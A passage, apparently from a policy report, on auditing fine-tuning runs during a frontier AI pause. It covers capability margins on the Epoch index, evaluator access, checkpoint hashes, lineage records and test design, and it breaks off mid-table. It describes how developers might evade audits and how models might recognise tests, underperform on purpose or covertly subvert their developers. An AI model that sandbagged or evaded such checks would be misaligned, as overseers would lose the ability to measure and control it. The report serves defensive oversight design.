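The frontier reading better fits the purpose of a frontier pause, because blocking R1 would not have prevented any new level of ability. But DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run and modify a model not far behind o1. A pause meant to stop powerful models from spreading would need the parent reading. That reading also freezes the ranking of companies, so those that are behind will resist it. The frontier reading lets them catch up, which the leaders may like even less.

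The parent reading is easier to apply, since one developer holds both models. Under the frontier reading, the best model may belong to a competitor or be unreleased. Evaluators should therefore measure the leading models when the pause begins and keep those scores as fixed limits. If "the best existing model" instead meant the best model at the time of each audit, every gain the audits missed would raise the limit for everyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns of a similar problem in companies' own safety policies, several of which measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry.

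The frontier reading has a loophole if it applies only to individual domains. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's Astra has the highest mathematics score, at 170, but scores 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. OpenAI could raise Astra's software score by three points without exceeding any existing model in either domain. Astra would then match the top score in both, which no model had done. A limit on overall ability would help, because Astra already had the highest overall score, 166 against 164 for Fable 5.1.

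One workable compromise is to apply the parent reading to any model within, say, five index points of the best pause-date score, and the frontier reading to the rest. V3 was more than nine points behind o1, so DeepSeek could have trained R1 from V3. R1 was three points behind o1, so the next run would have had to meet the parent reading.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a unit

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, become useless for comparison once most models score near 100%, and different models have often taken different ones. The index, which applies the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), deals with both problems through item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

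expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the recorded scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. These two anchors are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful.

The effect of one point on a test score depends on the slope. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML, which tests machine-learning work on unusual data, and ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

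| Index score | Expected on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

In this range, an extra index point adds about two percentage points on WeirdML and about five on ARC-AGI. Near the top of a test, a small rise in score can reflect a much larger rise in capability. By the formula, going from 50% to 53% on ARC-AGI takes about 0.6 index points, while going from 95% to 98% takes about 4.5. A three-percentage-point margin is therefore strict in the middle of a test and lax at the top. Index points correct for this in principle, but no unit makes a test reliable when both models score close to 100%, because a few lucky answers then change the result by several index points.

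Index points can also be roughly converted into time. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier Epoch AI analysis put the rate since April 2024 at about 15. One point is therefore worth about 25 days of frontier progress, and a two-point margin allows a single run to add about seven weeks of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the horizon, so two points mean tasks about a third longer.

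The conversion from points to days depends on the period. Before April 2024 the frontier rose by only about eight points a year, so a point took about 46 days. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, eight points above Astra, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. If evaluators recalculated the rate after such a jump, each point would equal fewer days, and a margin of "50 days" would permit a larger gain. The agreement should state the margin in points and use days only to explain it.

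The index is less precise than its decimal places suggest. Claude Opus 5, for example, scores 161.6 with a 90% interval from 158.9 to 164.7, a range equal to about five months of progress. A two-point margin can still be meaningful, because part of the uncertainty is about the benchmarks and shifts the parent and the tuned model in the same direction. The difference between them can therefore be more certain than either score. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for every quantity. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, lists direct comparison between models as one benefit of the change. An evaluator can calculate the gain for each plausible set of values and see how often it exceeds the margin.

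Published scores also change after publication. Epoch estimates everything jointly, so new results for one model can slightly change the scores of others that nobody has retested, and Epoch may also choose new anchors. An ordinary update could therefore turn a pass into a fail. To prevent this, the evaluator can fix the difficulties and slopes at their values when the pause began and estimate only the two models' capabilities, from the same benchmarks. Epoch already uses much the same method for its domain scores.

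The agreement must also specify whose index it uses. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has adapted Epoch's code for its own use and added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

Epoch warns that developers can train a model specifically for benchmarks to make it look better than it is. In an audit, a developer has a reason to do this with the parent model, because a higher starting score makes the gain from fine-tuning look smaller. If the pause is announced months ahead, companies will have time to do it. The private tests that the AI Futures Project recommends would also help here.

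### Limits for separate domains

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* states that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a run that greatly improved a model's hacking might barely raise its score on the index. A model that specialises in one field can also score low on the index while being very capable in that field.

Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and had to add 34 benchmarks for cybersecurity. An auditor could set a limit on each score, but the conversion of a point into 25 days doesn't apply to them, because Epoch scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, whatever the real pace in that domain. Because of this scaling, domain scores can't show whether cybersecurity is advancing faster than mathematics over several years, but they can show a sudden jump in one domain, which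 is what an auditor of a single run looks for.

The pass rule should rely mainly on limits for named domains, with the general index as a backstop for abilities that nobody thought to list. Domain limits can also differ in strictness. A pause meant to prevent AI systems from speeding up AI research could set a very small margin for AI research skills and a generous one for mathematics. Domain limits require more testing, however, and a domain score based on two or three benchmarks is less reliable than one based on dozens.

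### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

The closest existing rule is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already dealt with. For example, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for such a model. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions another exemption, from publishing summaries of the company's safety framework and model reports.

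To qualify, the new model must not outscore the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark by more than a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way the model could cause harm, and know of no differences in its design, abilities or safeguards that could raise the risk.

This is a before-and-after test, and the requirement that every score stay level rules out averaging. But the benchmark condition leaves most of the pass rule open. It doesn't name the benchmarks, specify how hard the evaluator must try to draw out each model's abilities, or put a number on "negligible". If "negligible" means within statistical error, a less precise test is easier to pass. On a test of 50 independent questions, two equally capable models that each get about half right can differ by almost 20 percentage points by chance. With 1,000 questions, the figure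 is about four. A developer who wanted the exemption would have a reason to choose the shorter test.

The comparison is also closer to the frontier reading than to the parent reading, because the reference model doesn't have to be the parent. A weak model could improve a lot and still qualify, as long as it didn't surpass a stronger model that had already been through the process. This makes sense for the Code's purpose, because if the stronger model's risks were acceptable, those of a weaker model with equally good safeguards should be too. Under the Code, a model that misses the exemption only has to go through the full assessment. But in an audit during a pause, the same comparison would decide whether the developer may use the model at all, so vagueness that is tolerable in the Code would cause constant disputes.

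### What companies' own frameworks require

Most large AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. Some versions have included rules for retesting a model after fine-tuning. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic also used to have a trigger for retesting based on accumulated fine-tuning.

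Under rules of this kind, several runs can take place between one test and the next, so an auditor cannot tell which run produced a gain. The result is also compared with a danger threshold rather than with the parent model's score, so a model could improve considerably and face no consequence if it remained below the threshold.

The thresholds are often vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including a pause in development, and didn't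 make clear who would make the final decision.

The scores measure what companies have committed to on paper in 2025, and a company may do more or less in practice. An audit still depends on the written commitments, because an outsider can only check a result against a commitment that is definite enough to break. California's SB 53 now lets the state fine a large developer up to a million dollars for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A numerical margin would make violations much easier to determine.

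### Verdicts and consequences

The evaluator will have a range of plausible gains. The run passes if the whole range lies within the margin and fails if the whole range lies above it. If the margin falls inside the range, the result is undecided.

DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 is an example of a close result. It scored 142.0 on the index, against 139.7 for the January version. If the January version is treated as the parent and the allowed margin is two points, the best estimate of the gain, about 2.3, is slightly over the limit. But the two scores' 90% intervals overlap, so neither a pass nor a fail would be justified without more tests.

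Until there is a verdict, the tuned model should stay quarantined in locked storage, accessible only to the people and systems that test it. The quarantine has to cover the company's own use as well as release to customers, because a model that helps with AI research can do so from inside the company. It should also cover intermediate checkpoints, which may be almost as capable as the final model, and the model's outputs, because a few thousand saved answers could be enough to transfer much of its capability to another model through distillation.

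An undecided result needs a deadline and a default outcome. Defaulting to a fail gives the developer a reason to help the evaluator get a clear answer, whereas defaulting to a pass after 30 days would reward the developer for making tests slow and imprecise. The drawback for the developer of defaulting to a fail is that some harmless runs will fail because the tests weren't good enough.

Retesting needs a limit too. Suppose a model is really over the margin but has a 20% chance of passing any one round by luck. If the developer can ask for new rounds until one goes well, the model has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three rounds and an 89% chance in ten. Each round also gives the developer another chance to learn what the tests contain. The agreement should fix the number of rounds in advance, and the evaluator should combine the results of all of them instead of using the latest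 or the best.

A developer can also respond to a fail by doing more training and submitting the model again. This may be honest, for example if they remove some programming data and repeat the run from the parent. Starting the new run from the failed checkpoint is much more suspicious, because a short round of training may teach the model to hide an ability without removing it. The simplest rule is to ban further training from a failed checkpoint and count every new attempt from the parent as a new declared run.

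If the model fails, the developer rolls back to the parent. Deleting the failed model immediately would destroy evidence that the developer may need for an appeal or the evaluator may need to find out why the score rose. Someone other than the developer can keep a sealed copy for both purposes until a fixed deletion date. Even after deletion, the developer's staff will still know that the method works, and they can use it again when the pause ends.

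Rollback is awkward when the run was meant to fix a safety problem, because the parent still has the problem. The developer could try a narrower run, put a filter around the parent, or withdraw it from service. The agreement should settle in advance whether emergency exemptions are allowed and who can grant them. Otherwise the developer will ask for one when refusal looks most dangerous.

### The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty

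Arms-control negotiators have had to set a numerical limit on something that neither side could predict or measure exactly. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT). Designers could not predict the yield of a new weapon precisely, so a test planned for just under the limit might exceed it by accident. The two governments therefore reached an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though neither specified a number for "slight". Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could demand consultations about them.

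Measurement was the larger difficulty. Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves, and American estimates were uncertain by roughly a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test could plausibly register as anything from 75 to 300. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists replied that waves travelled more efficiently from the main Soviet test site than from Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada overstated Soviet yields. The treaty provided for exchanges of data, including the yields of past explosions, that would have helped settle the dispute, but only after ratification. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site with instruments close to the blast. A new protocol then allowed such measurements for larger tests, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990.

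An AI audit could adopt the treaty's distinction between a breach and a violation. Some developers who declare their runs honestly will still exceed the margin slightly by accident, because nobody can forecast gains well. The right response is to discuss the cause with the developer and penalize only large or repeated breaches. Without this allowance, developers would have a strong reason to hide borderline results.

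Under the allowance, a developer that slightly exceeds the limit should escape punishment but still have to roll back the model, because a tuned model can be copied, used and trained further. A nuclear test slightly over its limit leaves nothing behind except what the designers learned. The number of forgiven breaches also has to stay small however many runs the company declares. The superpowers allowed each other one or two a year, while an AI company may carry out hundreds of fine-tuning runs in that time.

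The dispute over Soviet yields also shows why evaluators should calibrate their tests before using them to judge a run. They could have the developer and an outside team independently score several existing pairs of models, each consisting of a model and its fine-tuned version. If the two teams disagree by three points about an undisputed pair, a two-point margin is too small to resolve a dispute about a new one.

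## Giving evaluators access and confirming which model they test

The pass rule is of little use unless the evaluator has enough access to measure both models properly and tests the same model the developer later uses. The agreement therefore also has to specify the evaluator's access and how both sides will identify each checkpoint.

### What each level of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues against query-only audits because queries alone can miss serious failures and rarely explain the ones they find. An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access adds the developer's documents, code, data and internal test results.

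For an audit of a fine-tuning run, six levels are worth separating:

| Access | What the auditor can find out about the run |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether test scores rose for the model as customers meet it |
| Queries without safety filters | Whether ability rose, or the filters merely block less |
| Visible reasoning and token probabilities | Whether the model recognised the test or gave up on purpose; gains too small to change its answers |
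| Permission to fine-tune | Whether a little more training brings out an ability the tests missed |
| Weights | Which file the test used, and how far the run changed it |
| Training data, code and logs | What the run taught, and whether the data included the test questions |

Refusals are the main problem with the first level. Suppose a parent model refuses 30 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 40 of the other 70, while the tuned model refuses 5 and solves 52 of the other 95. The score has risen by twelve points, but the success rate on attempted tasks has fallen from 57% to 55%. Conversely, a safety run can hide a real gain by teaching the model to refuse more.

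Switching off the filters around a model does not prevent all refusals, because the model has also learned to refuse during training. Some developers keep a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses. But that version comes from a separate training run, so it is a different checkpoint from the one under audit. It is useful only if the developer made helpful-only versions of both the parent and the tuned model in the same way.

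Token probabilities can reveal a gain before it appears in the score. On a multiple-choice question, the probability a model gives to the right answer might rise from 10% to 35% while a wrong answer stays at 40%. The model's first choice is still wrong, so its score doesn't change, although it has learned something. Token probabilities help less with long tasks such as hacking, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on how the target responds.

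Training data and logs help the auditor interpret a result. If the fine-tuning data contained the test questions, the model may fail the audit because it memorised answers. If the parent model was already trained on those questions, the gain looks smaller than it is. Logs would also show if a run declared as medical record-keeping included hacking exercises. I expect an auditor with unfiltered queries and full logs to learn more about most runs than one who has the weights but no information about how they were produced.

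Formal standards cover only some of these levels. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the models' reasoning where available and the versions with the fewest safeguards. This access comes after release, which is too late for an audit that decides whether the developer may use the model.

### Outside testing before September 2026

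Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. METR had more access than was usual at the time when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. It had about four weeks before the release and could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about the model's development. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR doesn't accept payment from companies for such evaluations, though they have given it free use of their models.

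Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models at public expense. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given both several configurations of its systems, ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with documents on how the safeguards worked. The main purpose was to find ways around the safeguards. CAISI has more freedom with models whose weights are public. It evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 by downloading the weights and running them itself.

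These arrangements give an auditor useful experience in testing unreleased models. But like the companies' own retesting rules, they follow the product release schedule, so they can't isolate the effect of a single run. Apollo Research also points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and that the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as the model.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

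In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their work would include checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and examining training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment.

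Anthropic began giving the outside evaluator METR employee-level access in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

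Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. A middle tier would let evaluators publish without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluators could publicly dispute.

OpenAI announced four narrower pilots in November:

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
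| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Can sample checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's tests of alignment after training | Six weeks on site; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

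Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access is nothing like employee-level access. He notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

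None of these projects measures how much capability a fine-tuning run has added, but the access at OpenAI comes close to what such an audit would need. METR can compare checkpoints from a single run, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and examine code, datasets and reinforcement learning rewards. An auditor could use the same access to test both the parent model and the tuned model.

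Staffing would be a greater obstacle. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six people working 220 days a year have 1,320 working days. If the company carried out 300 fine-tuning runs a year, they would have about four days for each, even if they did nothing else. Most runs would therefore need automated tests, leaving the staff to study close results and the riskiest runs.

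In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asks for a legal requirement for embedded evaluators, alongside the mandatory tests and risk assessments already described. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days. A legal waiting period would give evaluators time to test a tuned model before the company could use it to speed up internal research. But someone would first have to decide whether the tuned model counts as more capable, which is what the audit measures.

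Amodei proposes that federal law be a minimum that states can exceed. He also thinks compliance should not protect companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A developer could therefore still have to pay for harm caused by its own carelessness, even if its model had passed an audit.

### The same checkpoint from training to use

A developer can cheat by making the gain from fine-tuning look smaller. It can submit a stronger checkpoint in place of the parent, which raises the starting score, or a weaker one in place of the tuned model, which lowers the final score. It could also submit the right model for testing and later use another.

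Evaluators can end up testing the wrong model even when no one intends to evade a rule, because a single run produces many checkpoints and companies prepare different versions for different purposes. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd.

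#### Hashes and custody

A cryptographic hash can identify a checkpoint without revealing its weights. The hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. In practice, nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. The developer gives the evaluator the parent's hash when it declares the run and the tuned model's hash when training ends. The evaluator then recalculates each hash on the machine that will run the test to check that it matches.

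The hash should cover everything that affects the model's answers, including the files that split text into tokens and any small add-on weights from fine-tuning. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run changes the hash and can slightly change performance, so the compressed version needs its own entry in the lineage record and at least a brief test.

A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but it doesn't prove which file produced the answers in a test. An evaluator who sends questions through the developer's ordinary interface can't see which model is answering them. To solve this, the developer and evaluator can share custody of an encrypted copy of each checkpoint, which neither can open alone. For each test, they unlock the copy together, check its hash and load it onto an isolated machine.

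After approval, evaluators need to check that the developer is using the approved model. They can send the same prompts to the live service and to the sealed copy and compare the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used such a statistical comparison in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) and found that 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models gave detectably different answers from Meta's published weights. A difference may come from compression, so it justifies an investigation but doesn't prove cheating. The comparison would be more sensitive if evaluators could see token probabilities. The prompts also need to look like ordinary traffic, or the developer could send only the evaluators' prompts to the approved model.

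#### Repeating part of the training

A hash identifies a checkpoint but doesn't show which data and computation produced it. An evaluator can check this by repeating part of the training. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, together with the data and settings used between them. The evaluator picks some of these intervals, reruns the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and sees whether the result matches the checkpoint at the end.

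With a checkpoint every 100 steps, for instance, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would have 104 intervals. If a developer had falsified five of them, an evaluator who repeated 20 at random would have a 66% chance of finding at least one, and repeating 50 would raise the chance to 97%. But a developer who swaps in a checkpoint from a secret run needs to falsify only the interval where the swap takes place, and repeating 20 at random would catch it only 19% of the time. Comparing weights takes little compute, so the evaluator should first look for intervals where the weights changed unusually much and repeat those.

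The match will rarely be exact, because processors can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. The evaluator therefore has to allow some tolerance, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Reinforcement learning is also harder to check because the model generates its own training examples partly by chance. The developer has to save those examples and their rewards, and the evaluator has to check that the recorded checkpoint could plausibly have produced them.

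*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data designed to fool this kind of check as an open research problem. For now, repeated training is best treated as strong evidence against careless or crude falsification, but weaker evidence against falsification by a well-prepared state or company.

#### The lineage record

The lineage record connects these checks. Each entry should list the data, code and computation used, the date, the people responsible, and the hashes of the parent and new checkpoints. If each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, nobody can rewrite an old entry without changing every later hash. The evaluator only has to keep the most recent hash to detect such a change.

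The record should also cover abandoned checkpoints, so that developers can't start another run from a failed model unnoticed. Some models have more than one parent, because developers can average the weights of several checkpoints. The record should include distillation too, since a log that tracks only weights would miss a model trained on a failed checkpoint's outputs.

### Declared and undeclared runs

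A complete lineage record still contains only what the developer has entered. Baker and colleagues separate the verification of declared uses of computing power from the search for undeclared ones, and divide each task in two. Applied to fine-tuning, the four questions are:

| Task in Baker and colleagues' framework | Question for the audit | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Verify model histories | Did the declared run produce this checkpoint? | Lineage record, repeated training |
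| 1B. Evaluate declared models | Did capability rise beyond the margin? | Before-and-after tests |
| 2A. Account for known computing power | Did a known data centre carry out other training? | Network monitors, power measurements |
| 2B. Find hidden data centres | Did anyone train a model somewhere else? | Inspections, satellite images, intelligence |

Comparing scores answers only question 1B. A developer could submit 50 harmless runs, pass every audit, and do its own research with a model from a fifty-first run that it never submitted. Better tests of the 50 submitted runs would not reveal the extra one.

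Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features in AI chips. Two rely on devices outside the chips, with one layer using monitors that read the data passing between chips and the other using sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. States could introduce some of the staff-based measures fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that it will remain possible to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

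The larger problem for this audit is that fine-tuning can take far less computation than the runs Baker and colleagues designed their framework to oversee, which use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months supply about 2.9 million chip-hours. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 100,000, and s1 took about seven. If an inspector could account for 99% of the computation at a site with 100,000 chips, the other 1% would be enough to complete the R1-Zero run in just over four days.

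Smaller sites are even harder to find. Scher cites research that found developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 processors for about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Nobody can fine-tune a closed frontier model without its weights, and only a few systems should hold them. Auditors can therefore ask for a log of every time someone copies the weights or loads them for training, and compare it with the declared runs. This is probably a more practical way to find small secret runs than measuring a data centre's electricity use. It doesn't work if the weights are public or stolen.

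The other evidence comes from people. Von Arx's complaint about Slack matters more here than for the tests themselves, because staff are likely to mention an undeclared run in their messages. Scher suggests having at least five employees in different divisions regularly state that no forbidden research is under way. He also proposes rewarding whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than two billion dollars since 2010. These measures work better for large projects, because a small run may be known to only two or three people, all of whom supported it.

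### Secrecy, security and independence

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model without safeguards, and each additional copy is another opportunity for theft. Training data and code contain trade secrets. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies.

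An audit of fine-tuning can work under that restriction, because the parent and the tuned model normally have the same architecture and the evaluator only has to compare what they can do. Data and logs are harder to do without. Scher proposes that an AI system could screen code, experiment logs and research documents and show inspectors only the findings relevant to compliance. The same system could look for hacking exercises in a medical dataset. But inspectors would have to be sure that it had seen all the data and that nobody had tampered with it.

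Having evaluators work on site reduces the risk of theft, because the weights never leave the building. METR's team at Anthropic already uses company hardware, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment among its protocols. Under Anthropic's agreement, METR staff who work with the company on other projects are separated from the embedded team and cannot see its work.

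On-site testing protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's, because the developer may be able to record the questions on its own machines and train the next model on them. Auditors who want to keep their tests private need an environment that neither side fully controls. One option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can run encrypted material without showing it to the machine's owner. The developer supplies the encrypted model, the evaluator supplies the encrypted tests, and only the agreed results come out. The processor can also sign a statement of which software and model it loaded, which would help the evaluator confirm which model it tested.

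Some chips already offer such features, but Baker and colleagues warn of unsolved technical problems and of suppliers whom one side may not trust. They also suggest using small computing clusters that both parties physically secure, which seems realistic for capability tests because running a model takes far less equipment than training it. A hacking test would need its targets and tools inside the secured cluster.

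Publication has been harder to settle than physical security. According to CNA, Reuters had reported in October that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly meets these terms. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent evidence.

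A fine-tuning audit should cause fewer disputes over what to publish, because the public needs only the verdict, the size of the gain with its uncertainty range, and a list of the access the developer refused. None of these reveals how to build the model. The agreement can guarantee their publication before anyone knows the result, while still allowing the evidence behind them to be redacted.

An evaluator also needs to be able to report an unwelcome result without losing future contracts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work for OpenAI. In an earlier legislative proposal, described by The Decoder, Anthropic recommended evaluators without financial ties to the developer and a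 system for rating and assigning them, to prevent companies from choosing the most lenient one. For this audit, a regulator could charge every developer a fee and assign the evaluators, so that a company that failed an audit couldn't hire a different evaluator for the next one.

Employees need protection as well. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration, and he fears the dismissals will discourage others from speaking to evaluators. Whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them, an audit agreement should state which information staff may share and protect those who share it. Otherwise, an employee who knows about an undeclared run may reasonably decide it is safer to keep quiet.

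## Choosing tests that can register a gain

An evaluator with full access to both models can still miss a gain if the parent already solves nearly everything in the test set. In every domain the pause covers, the evaluator therefore needs sound tasks that the parent sometimes fails and that neither model was trained on.

### Domains and difficulty

Each domain needs a quick test that a program can score, and a slower one, closer to real work, for the riskier runs. A reasonable starting set might be:

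| Domain | Quick test | Slower test |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development | Make a small training program faster or more accurate | An open research question, with researchers judging the result |
| Hacking | Exploit flaws in isolated software | Attack a simulated network while defenders watch it |
| Biology and chemistry | Find the mistake in a laboratory procedure | Novices attempt harmless laboratory work with the model's help |
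| Long autonomous tasks | Build a program to a precise specification | A vaguely described project that experts grade |
| General reasoning | New mathematics and science problems | Unsolved problems, with specialists checking the answers |

Every audit should cover all five domains, whatever the declared purpose of the run, because training can affect capabilities well outside its subject. The developer should know the domains and margins in advance but not which tasks the evaluator will draw.

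Even a wide choice of domains leaves gaps. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out that evaluators can test only for abilities they have thought of. They also note that a model's score on a set of questions predicts its performance on similar questions, but real tasks don't come from a standard set. Using two quite different formats in each domain reduces this problem. For example, an evaluator can then see whether a model that improved at multiple-choice questions about software flaws also improved at exploiting them.

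Within each domain, task difficulty should vary around the parent's level. Out of 100 hacking tasks, the parent might almost always solve 10, sometimes solve 60 and almost never solve 30. A small improvement will change the score most on the middle 60. The hardest 30 can detect an ability that the parent lacked altogether, and the easiest 10 can detect losses. If the tuned model fails several easy tasks, the evaluator should ask whether it is underperforming on purpose.

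How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to which group it belongs in. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around its time horizon. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who picked tasks by length alone would get only about a third in the useful middle group, so the evaluator also needs to pilot the tasks on the parent model.

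The pilot results must not also serve as the parent's official score. Suppose the parent has a 50% chance on each of 100 tasks, tries each one once, and fails 50. The evaluator keeps those 50 as "hard" tasks and records the parent's score on them as zero. An identical model would solve about 25 of them on a new attempt, which would look like a gain of 50 percentage points without any training. The evaluator should choose the tasks first and then test the parent on them again.

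### The measurement ceiling

Every test has a measurement ceiling, a level above which stronger and weaker models get the same score. Suppose the parent model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly and the audit allows a margin of three points. The tuned model can gain at most four points, so it fails the audit only if it answers every question correctly.

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows how much improvement this can hide. The table covers a hypothetical case in which fine-tuning adds five index points (about four months of frontier progress) and the test has the same slope as ARC-AGI.

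| Parent's score | Tuned model's expected score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
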